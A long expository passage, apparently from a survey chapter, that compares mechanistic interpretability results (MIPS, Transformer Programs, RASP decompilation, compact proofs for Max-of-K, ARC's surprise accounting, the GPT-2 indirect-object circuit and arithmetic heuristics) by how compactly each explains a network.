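Nanda and colleagues found their formula by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated the whole process for recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The method, called MIPS, has four stages.

1. It searches for the smallest network that solves the task with 100% test accuracy.
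2. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state, which alters the weights but not the outputs, to make the weights as simple as possible. It then rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It sorts the hidden states into clusters and labels them with integers or bits, so that lookup tables describe the network.
4. It looks for the shortest formulae that reproduce the tables and inserts them into a Python loop.

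MIPS produced fully correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks could learn perfectly, so the success rate applies only to extraction from perfect networks. The method recovered the usual way of adding binary numbers with a carry bit, sums of the last two to seven numbers, and three simulations of Newtonian motion. It failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, running minimum and maximum, balanced parentheses and all three majority tasks. It could extract the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four.

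Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons MIPS fails. In some networks, noise put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, and no simple formula fits a table with errors. Other networks, including those for majority, stored information in continuous values, so they had no small set of states to label. The search also scales badly because MIPS tries every assignment of bit strings to clusters, which means 40,320 assignments for three bits and 21 trillion for four.

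The choice of coordinates strongly affects how readable the program is. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its second stage produced a program full of constants such as 198, 472 and 483. With that stage, it produced a program that keeps the last five numbers in five variables and adds them.

That program is readable but not shorter than the network. It has a little over 200 characters, or about 1,700 bits, while a recurrent network with five hidden numbers and linear updates needs 41 weights, which take 656 bits. A programmer could write the same function in 43 characters, or 344 bits, about half the length of the weights. Because MIPS starts from the smallest network it can find, a shorter description saves far fewer bits than it does for the modular addition transformer.

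### Transformers that convert to code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict the network so that it always corresponds to a program, rather than extracting one after training. They build on RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation decides which tokens attend to which, "aggregate" collects information from the selected tokens, and element-wise operations correspond to the MLP.

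In a Transformer Program, each variable has its own place in the list of numbers that represents a token. An attention head reads three variables and draws on exactly one token. It finds that token with a table that pairs each value of one variable with a value of another. The MLP becomes a lookup table. The network is trained with probabilities over these discrete choices. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most likely choices and print the result as Python code that does exactly what the network does.

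One example program has two attention heads and variables with ten possible values. Each head's table takes 33 bits, and naming the variables that the two heads read adds about 8 bits in total, so the learned part of the program takes about 75 bits. The printed attention code has 37 lines, mostly because it writes out the tables as a series of conditions. The first head mostly attends to the preceding position. A description such as "one position back" would take only a few characters, but it would be inexact because position 9 attends to position 0.

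Lookup tables grow quickly with the number of inputs. If each variable has ten possible values, a table with two inputs has 100 rows and one with four has 10,000. Representing words takes even more space. For tasks on natural text, Friedman and colleagues represent each word by several discrete variables whose values the network learns. If a vocabulary has 10,000 words and each word gets four variables with 64 possible values, the table of words alone takes 240,000 bits.

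Friedman and colleagues report that their programs perform about as well as standard transformers of similar size on algorithmic tasks, text classification and recognising names in text. Researchers can also analyse the code with ordinary software tools. One tool, cited in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), translates the programs into logical formulae and verifies them with an automatic solver. But the short description applies to the restricted network, and it doesn't show that a standard transformer with the same accuracy contains a similar program.

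The same applies to networks made by Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. The program is a short description of the weights for anyone who has the compiler. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that these transformers often have more layers than they need.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first translate each network into D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses the same kind of attention as real transformers. The translation is exact if a linear function can replace each layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations.

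Like the translations into logic, this exact program can be very long. It has a separate variable for every path through the network, so with four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by about five. A one-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string becomes a program of 56 lines, while a four-layer transformer for this task becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

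Huang and colleagues then remove every unnecessary part and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library. Both programs shrink to three lines, which count how often each character occurs, turn the counts into logits, and output a prediction. Nearly all the shortening comes from this ablation rather than from translating the networks into programs.

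A decompilation is considered successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, meaning that both give the same top prediction at every position that counted in training. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and the tests used inputs of up to 150.

| Tasks | Network also works on longer inputs | Decompiled | Network fails on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
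| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Several of the programs match algorithms that theorists had already proposed. To copy a string without repeated characters, the network records the character before each position, finds the earlier position that follows the current character, and outputs the character there. To sort numbers, it repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the current one.

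The number of lines understates the length of these programs, because a line can contain a whole matrix. A matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 positions takes 360,000 bits at 16 bits per entry. The library reduces the matrix to a few characters if it only encodes "look one position back", but the sorting program still contains a learned matrix and a learned function. The 90% threshold also allows a program to be wrong on one input in ten. Marking those errors takes about 0.47 bits per input, not counting the corrections.

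Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that networks that fail to generalize to longer inputs don't contain short programs. This is plausible, since such networks may rely on many special cases, but a failed search cannot prove it. They acknowledge that their method can miss a short program, for example when no linear function can replace the layer normalization. When they required a match only on the lengths used in training, they decompiled some of these networks too.

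### Tasks with rules and natural text

If a network adds perfectly modulo 113, its behaviour can be described briefly without looking inside it, because the task has a short description. It is more informative to find that the network's mechanism can also be described briefly, at least approximately, even though training did not directly reward a short explanation.

The experimental setups also favoured short descriptions. Nanda and colleagues used strong weight decay, Michaud and colleagues looked for the smallest network that solved each task, and Huang and colleagues selected the network that worked best on longer inputs for each task. Their success rates are therefore not estimates of how often a short program can describe an arbitrary trained network.

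Unlike these tasks, natural text also contains many facts, such as birthdays, that follow no rule. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the model's training data are so varied.

Small size alone does not make a network easy to describe either. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, fewer than the modular addition transformer has. Claude correctly identified some patterns in the output layer but showed no sign of tracing the computation from image to answer. It mistook a classifier of satellite images for one trained on photographs of animals. These were mostly single runs, without tools, so they show how hard the weights are to read but not how short their best description is.

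Language models may still contain short programs for particular tasks. Huang and colleagues point to induction heads, attention heads in real language models that continue a repeated sequence much as their copying program does. Extracting such a program from a language model would explain one behaviour in a few lines but leave most of the model's weights undescribed.

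## Proof length as a measure of explanation

Huang and colleagues checked their extracted programs by running them on test inputs, which doesn't establish what happens on other inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test, which uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs. They measure the proof's length by the computation needed to check it. If two proofs give equally tight bounds, the shorter one rests on a more compressed explanation.

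### What a proof has to check

The theorem states that a network answers at least a fraction b of all inputs correctly. Its proof has two parts. One is a general argument that some calculation C never overestimates the accuracy of any network M with the given architecture:

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

The other part is the record of running C on the actual weights, which produces b. Gross and colleagues expect any reasonable general argument to be much shorter than the list of weights, so they measure only the record, by counting its arithmetic operations.

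The longest proof considered runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of how the network works, but without an explanation, there is no justification for using one calculation to cover several inputs. At the other extreme, the statement that the accuracy is at least 0% needs no computation. Knowing the mechanism helps by showing that some inputs are equivalent. For example, if a network provably ignores the order of the four items in an input, one run covers up to 24 orderings.

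An explanation usually leaves out part of the network. A proof assumes that this part takes whatever value reduces accuracy the most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, in contrast to mean ablation, which sets the part to its average. The resulting lower bound on accuracy holds whatever the unexplained part does, but it can be far below the true accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading mechanistic explanations from any source, because an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. These proofs are short compared with running the network on every input, but not compared with the weight file, since a calculation that takes every weight into account needs at least as many steps as there are weights.

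### The Max-of-K transformer

Gross and colleagues trained transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network has 8,320 weights. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on fewer than 2.5% of the inputs, and the networks reached an average accuracy of 99.92%.

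The networks find the largest number in two steps.

1. **Attention.** The head attends more to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies the attention it gets by 3.4. Between 40 and 39, the head splits its attention about 77 to 23, and between 40 and 37 about 98 to 2.
2. **Copying.** Each number the head attends to raises its own logit more than any other. This fails for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but the failure matters only if all four inputs are that small, which happens about once in 7,000 inputs.

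The attention scores form a 64 by 64 table, with a row for each possible last number in the input and a column for each number the head can attend to. This table is almost a rank-one matrix, as its largest singular value is on average 620 times the second largest. The rows are nearly identical, so the last number hardly affects which numbers the head attends to. Position hardly matters either, since average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93% when Gross and colleagues removed its effect on attention.

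### From every input to a few thousand cases

The brute-force proof takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations, or about 141 trillion. The next proof uses only the fact that the network consists of an attention step, a copying step and a direct connection from the last number to the output. For the input 5, 17, 40, 12 and any wrong answer, the network's score for that answer minus its score for 40 has the same sign as a sum with one term for each of the four numbers. If the last number and the largest one stay fixed, this sum is the average of the sums for 5, 5, 40, 12 and 17, 17, 40, 12. If the network gets both of those inputs right, both sums are negative for every wrong answer, so their average is negative and the network gets the original input right too.

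It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof accounts for the small effects of position by assuming the worst ordering. This leaves about 179,000 cases, a number that grows with the cube of the vocabulary, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Each case can account for many inputs. Suppose the largest and last numbers are fixed, and 30 smaller values pass the check for the two remaining positions. The network is then right on 3 × 30² = 2,700 inputs, because the largest number can be in any of the first three positions.

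Subcubic proofs need the full description of the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Because attention falls off so quickly, the proof can treat all numbers below the largest by some minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5, alike and assume that each has the worst effect of any of them. The proof counts inputs whose second-largest number is closer than that as wrong, and in one network these make up 6.9% of all inputs. It also assumes the worst effect of the direct connection instead of checking it for each pair of numbers. Some versions replace the table of attention scores with a rank-one matrix and a bound on the error.

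Adding up worst cases found separately can make a bound looser than necessary. Suppose one quantity is y and another is −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minima add up to −10, because the first occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this looseness by moving the average of one quantity to the other before taking the minima. In the basic subcubic proof, this doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation.

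| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, without moving averages across | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, low-rank attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Subcubic, cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to the nearest power of two. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The subcubic proofs need only 8 to 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, and the accuracy they prove is at least 25 points lower than the cubic proof's.

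The advantage over brute force grows with the number of inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which no computer could perform. The cubic proof took under two minutes and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Length, tightness and understanding

The last column of the table gives the number of unexplained dimensions, which are the values one still has to look up after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits to look up for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves only five tables with 12,800 entries in total.

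That is still more than the 8,320 weights. The proofs with the fewest unexplained dimensions leave roughly half as many numbers as the network has weights, a much smaller saving than the 4,800-fold reduction for the modular addition formula. One reason is the copying step, whose table has 4,096 entries. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the table's effects without calculating every entry. The short description "the head copies what it attends to" leaves out how reliably each number is copied.

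Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on each network: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. This is partly by construction, because a proof with fewer numbers to look up usually needs fewer operations. In a separate, more informative comparison of similar proofs, a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee at the same length. Among subcubic proofs that treat the attention scores as a rank-one matrix, the bound was tighter for networks whose scores were closer to rank one. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

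Across all strategies, the relation between understanding and tightness is reversed, and proofs that use more of the mechanism have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The shortest proofs depend most on the mechanism but also discard the most detail, so neither length nor tightness is a useful score on its own.

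### Structureless noise

A description of the rank-one matrix with noise from the first section can leave out the noise if it doesn't have to be exact, but a proof has to account for the noise because it might change an answer. Suppose 1,000 deviations of 0.01 contribute to a logit, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum is typically about 0.3, but it could be as large as 10. The proof must either include the calculation of the sum, which makes it longer, or allow for a sum of 10, which weakens the bound.

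The problem gets worse when noisy parts feed into one another. The table of attention scores in the Max-of-K network is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each, which left four matrices that look like noise. The product of these four is the error in the attention scores. In one network, the error changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85, but finding this out requires multiplying all four matrices. Cheaper methods give much higher limits:

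| Method | Limit on the error | Equivalent difference between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them, then combine worst cases | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Combine worst cases one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | 2,732 | 400 |

A singular value is the strength of one of a matrix's rank-one parts. For each limit, the last column gives the difference between two numbers that would change the attention score by the same amount. With a limit of 97, the proof can't rule out that noise makes the head attend more to 26 than to 40. With a limit of 2,732, it can't rule out anything, since no two numbers differ by more than 63. Combining worst cases one matrix at a time, instead of multiplying some of the matrices first, lowered the proven accuracy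 of this network from 63.5% to 29.3%.

The noise may have some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four matrices with random numbers of similar size, the largest difference averaged 1.31, and the real value of 1.85 was about four standard deviations higher. They suspect that training tolerates larger errors when the largest number is higher, because the gap to the second-largest is then usually wider. But this pattern makes the errors worse and doesn't help to limit them.

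Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, a short explanation of the mechanism could be correct and still not lead to a short proof. Failing to find a short proof is then weak evidence against the explanation, since the only obstacle may be that unlikely coincidences are hard to rule out.

### An MLP that calculates an area

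The Max-of-K networks are easier to compress than most because they have no MLP. Two matrices applied in a row can be multiplied into one, unless there is a ReLU between them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same measure of length to the MLPs of networks that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method. Zhong and colleagues had established what these MLPs compute by running them on every input, a brute-force proof that doesn't shorten the description of the MLP.

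Yip and colleagues found that almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency k and has its own angle φ. Let w = 2πk/59. Apart from a factor that depends only on a − b, the neuron computes

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))

and adds the result to the logit of each answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The angle in the output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in the input weights. The angles of the neurons with the same frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so summing over these neurons is like adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is its contribution at φ and whose width comes from the size of its weights. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become the integral

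∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The MLP therefore converts the half-angle w(a + b)/2, which the network gets by averaging its two inputs, into the full angle it needs for the output.

This makes it possible to bound the error for all inputs at once. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle, the rectangle's height differs from the curve by at most twice the distance from φ. Adding up these differences gives a bound that does not depend on a, b or c. Running the MLP on every input takes a number of steps proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights, whereas this approach is intended to take a number proportional to their sum. With 3,481 inputs and about 131,000 weights, the product is about 456 million steps and the sum is about 135,000,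 ignoring constant factors.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the limits on the error were between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. Anything below 100% is better than assuming that the integral is zero, so the explanation captures something real. The actual errors were only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation between stretches of the curve with too many rectangles and stretches with too few, and they know no way to account for this with little computation.

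In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Those networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were all below 10% for 82% of these frequencies. The other 51 networks may need a longer description.

The same analysis explains why the Clock formula fit the main network's logits better than the Pizza formula, even though the Clock formula describes a different mechanism and is less faithful to the network. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits, and the Pizza formula explained 86%. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This second response helps where the Pizza method is weakest, when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, and it makes the logits more like those of the Clock. Yip and colleagues discovered this only by examining the neurons.

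The calculation does not yet prove a bound for the whole network. It covers the integration error but leaves out some smaller terms, such as the MLP's biases. A complete description would list the frequencies, the angle and width of each of the 512 neurons, and the directions in which the network stores each frequency. With four frequencies, the MLP's description would take roughly 3,000 numbers, about one for every 40 weights. A proof would still have to bound the network's deviations from this pattern.

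### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC funded the Max-of-K work but considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. It argues that a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including structureless noise unrelated to the behaviour, and that it is notoriously hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to doubt it.

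ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, a best guess made by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the digits of π, the guess is that each digit appears one tenth of the time. In the example of 1,000 deviations, treating the signs as random gives an estimated sum of around 0.3, whereas a proof would allow for 10. If someone later finds that the signs all agree, the estimate has to change, but the proof does not.

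ARC applied this to the Max-of-K network with an argument that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were, which supports the idea that most of the loss in the proofs comes from worst cases that do not occur. But an estimate can be too high, and a network could contain rare failures that depend on structure nobody has noticed. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's online overview of research agendas, describes a later goal that addresses this worry, which is to develop methods whose predictions are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling the network's outputs.

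### Counting the surprise in a Boolean circuit

A heuristic explanation has no proof length, so ARC measures it by surprise accounting. The total surprise, in bits, is the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation relies on plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. These two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those, they share a unit and can be added.

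The Boolean circuit from the first section, which always outputs TRUE, shows how the terms trade off. Its top and bottom halves take the same eight inputs and have seven AND or OR gates each, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

| Noticed so far | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Placement of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
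| Pairing of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so the final OR gate lowers the surprise of each output from 1 bit to 0.415.

The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of gate inputs, with one input from each half, and each pair adds 1 bit to the explanation. This pattern makes the two halves start from opposite values. The values stay opposite if an AND gate is paired with an OR gate, but the relation is lost if the gates are the same. If the gates are assumed to be random, the correlation therefore halves at each of the three layers, from −1 to −0.125. This makes the probability of TRUE at the final gate 0.78125, which reduces the surprise by just enough to offset the 15 bits. Specifying the pairing of AND and OR gates then adds 7 more bits and removes all the remaining surprise.

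ARC sees no further structure to exploit, because the top half was random and the bottom half was built as its negation. But a weaker observation is enough. Each pair of gates can be AND–AND, AND–OR, OR–AND or OR–OR, and only one of these combinations would allow the circuit to output FALSE (AND–AND or OR–OR, depending on the NOT gates that follow). Noticing that a pair avoids that combination takes 0.415 bits instead of 1, which reduces the total for seven pairs from 7 bits to 2.9, and the total surprise from 23 to 18.9.

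Ordinary compression only requires a short description of the circuit's behaviour, and a program that always prints TRUE gives one in very few bits. Surprise accounting also requires an explanation of why these particular gates produce that behaviour, which the program doesn't provide. For memorised facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as good enough if no explanation of the network's answers has a lower total surprise.

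One objection is that the count depends on the reference class, the set of alternatives from which the circuit is supposed to have come. The starting figure of 256 bits comes from treating each output as a separate coin toss. But a circuit of this shape has only 45 binary choices: AND or OR for each of 15 gates, and a NOT or none at each of their 30 inputs. By the argument above, at least one in 491,000 random settings of these choices always outputs TRUE. Compared with random circuits of the same shape, the behaviour therefore has a surprise of at most 18.9 bits before any explanation. The explanation seems to remove over 90% of the surprise if the alternatives are random outputs, but none if they are random circuits of the same shape.

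One reply is to fix the class in advance, as one fixes the language when measuring description length. The totals still depend on that choice, but one can compare competing explanations of the same behaviour. This does not settle which class is right, and a class chosen to suit an explanation could make almost any coincidence seem to add little to the total.

ARC suggests limiting that freedom by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a neural network, the natural class would then be networks with random starting weights, and the explanation would have to account for what training changed. ARC expects this to require fitting the explanation alongside the network during training. The amount of optimisation would also have to be measured for a trained network, whereas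 in the Boolean example it is known because someone built the circuit by hand.

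## Circuits in language models and the weights they leave unexplained

The networks that Gross, Yip and their colleagues analysed have fewer than 200,000 weights each. For language models, researchers usually propose a circuit and test it by ablation. A diagram of the circuit often fits on one page, but the parts it shows can contain millions of weights.

### Choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Given the list of names, one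 line of Python with about 40 characters can do this.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56. This test is easy because it compares only two names. The model gave the correct name an average probability of just 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the task.

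Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's output along a chosen path with its output on a similar sentence that had three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, they counted that head as important and looked for the heads that influenced it, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

1. **Detecting the repeated name.** Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position. Induction heads do the same with the help of previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the next.
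2. **Suppressing it.** Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence. There it lowers the attention that the next group of heads pays to "John".
3. **Copying the other name.** Three name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The circuit also includes two negative name mover heads, which lower the logits of the names they attend to, and eight backup name mover heads, which copy names mainly when the regular name movers are missing.

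### What the ablations established

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference changed by 0.46, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. They took the averages from sentences with the same template but three different names. This keeps grammatical information in the ablated heads, so the circuit explains which name gets the higher logit but not how the model predicts that a name should come next.

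They also checked for unnecessary heads. For every head in the circuit, they found a setting in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test was stricter than the one Arora and colleagues use. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining logit differences. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the two values would stay close for every set. They stayed close for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But among the 67 million possible sets, a greedy search found some for which the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference.

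The backup heads show why faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. By faithfulness alone, the shorter description would be better, although it omits the heads that compensate when the name movers are removed.

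### 95 bits and 5.1 million weights

There are about 2⁹⁵ ways to choose 26 heads out of 144, so naming the heads in the circuit takes 95 bits. Assigning each head to one of seven classes takes at most 73 more. One class can influence another class's queries, keys or values (queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies). Recording which of these connections exist takes 126 bits, one for each possible connection, and brings the diagram to about 300 bits.

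Each head has four matrices with 768 × 64 entries, or 196,608 weights. The 26 heads together have 5.1 million.

| What the description contains | Bits |
|---|---|
| Names of the 26 heads | 95 |
| Names, classes and connections | 294 |
| Weights of the 26 heads | 82 million |
| All weights the ablated model still uses | 1.6 billion |
| All weights of GPT-2 small | 2.0 billion |

Like Arora and colleagues' list of neurons, the diagram names parts without specifying what they compute. Even the 82 million bits are not enough to run the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, embeddings and normalization layers intact in their faithfulness test, so the model they ran had lost only the weights of 118 heads, about a fifth of the model's weights. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but the model could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first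 layer at once.

A description of what each head does could replace some of these weights. Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy whatever name they attend to. They applied the two matrices that determine a head's output to each name and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. The name was there in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. "Copies names" takes 12 characters, while the two matrices have 98,304 weights. But the description is approximate, and the faithfulness test used the original matrices, so the 87% measures how well the researchers chose the heads, not how much performance would remain if verbal descriptions replaced the weights.

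### Adding more tasks

The circuit covers one kind of sentence, but a language model handles many others. Describing more of the model's behaviour requires more circuits, and the total length of the description depends on how many parts those circuits share.

If each task used 26 of the 144 heads, chosen at random, ten tasks would involve about 124 of them. A description that includes the weights of every head it names would soon contain nearly all the heads' weights. Each further circuit would add only about 300 bits, but the total would be no shorter than the weights.

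Verbal descriptions of the heads could save much more. Suppose each description takes 250 characters, or 2,000 bits. If every head did the same thing in every task, describing all 144 heads would take 288,000 bits, while their weights take 453 million. If the 26 heads in each task instead needed new descriptions, each task would add 52,000 bits, and the descriptions would be longer than the weights after about 8,700 tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks a language model's behaviour contains, or how to separate one task from another.

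The indirect-object circuit shows that a head's role can change. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit their output marks the position of the first "John". Describing them only as continuing repeated sequences would be incomplete, so the list needs a second entry for the same heads. A broader description might cover both roles but would be less specific about each.

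### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Arithmetic has short rules, but a language model may not use them to calculate. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four language models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Every number was a single token, which in Llama means at most 1,000. A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs had a faithfulness of 0.96. The heads move the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. Keeping about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these 16 layers was enough for high faithfulness.

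Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron contributes a little to the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator into such patterns. They counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with those the pattern predicted.

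Ablation supports the classification. Removing the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that heuristic applies to, with a smaller drop on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because the model uses several heuristics on each prompt.

By a rough calculation, this explanation is longer than a rule but shorter than a lookup table. Naming the 3,200 neurons for addition takes about 24,000 bits. Adding 20 bits for each neuron's pattern and 16 for its strength brings the total to about 140,000. A table of all additions with results up to 1,000 has 501,501 entries and takes 5 million bits, about 36 times as many. The expression a + b takes 24 bits, but it does not reproduce the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that prompts with wrong answers had more heuristic neurons than prompts with right answers,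 but these neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct logit. A list of patterns without strengths would therefore not reproduce the mistakes either.

About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operators are important for no other operator. If this percentage holds for all 3,200 neurons per operator, the four lists contain between 7,520 and 9,280 different neurons instead of 12,800. Sharing would then shorten the combined list by only 28% to 41%, even if one description of each neuron covered every operator that uses it.

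Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories of heuristics themselves, so different categories might give a shorter description. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that language models represent numbers with frequencies when they add, somewhat like the small modular addition networks. Nikankin and colleagues regard this as one part of a larger mechanism. Their results are good evidence that the model does not run one clean algorithm, but they do not prove that 140,000 bits is close to the shortest possible description.

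### Many explanations for one small network

Even a network that computes a simple function perfectly can have thousands of circuit explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only 25 weights, so they could test every possible circuit.

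In one study, researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each one as a Boolean circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate whose output matched the neuron's activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

The opposite approach, which starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, was no more decisive. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons. In each match, changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons.

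Specifying one of these 45,702 explanations takes about 15.5 bits, whereas the truth table of XOR takes 4. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the researchers tested only the sparser circuits and assigned gates only to single neurons.

XOR has four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They think anyone who believes this problem disappears at scale should show why, though they do not claim that language models must have it.

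One response to having several explanations is to choose the shortest, as the MDL principle recommends. Méloux and colleagues object that a single extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm, and in their experiments, more than one circuit remained even when sparse circuits were preferred. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest circuit is also intractable in general. Another response is that an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour and let people change it, so several can be acceptable. Having several is harmless if the aim is just a short description of the behaviour, but it matters if one also claims that the network works as that description implies, because a longer explanation may pass the same tests.

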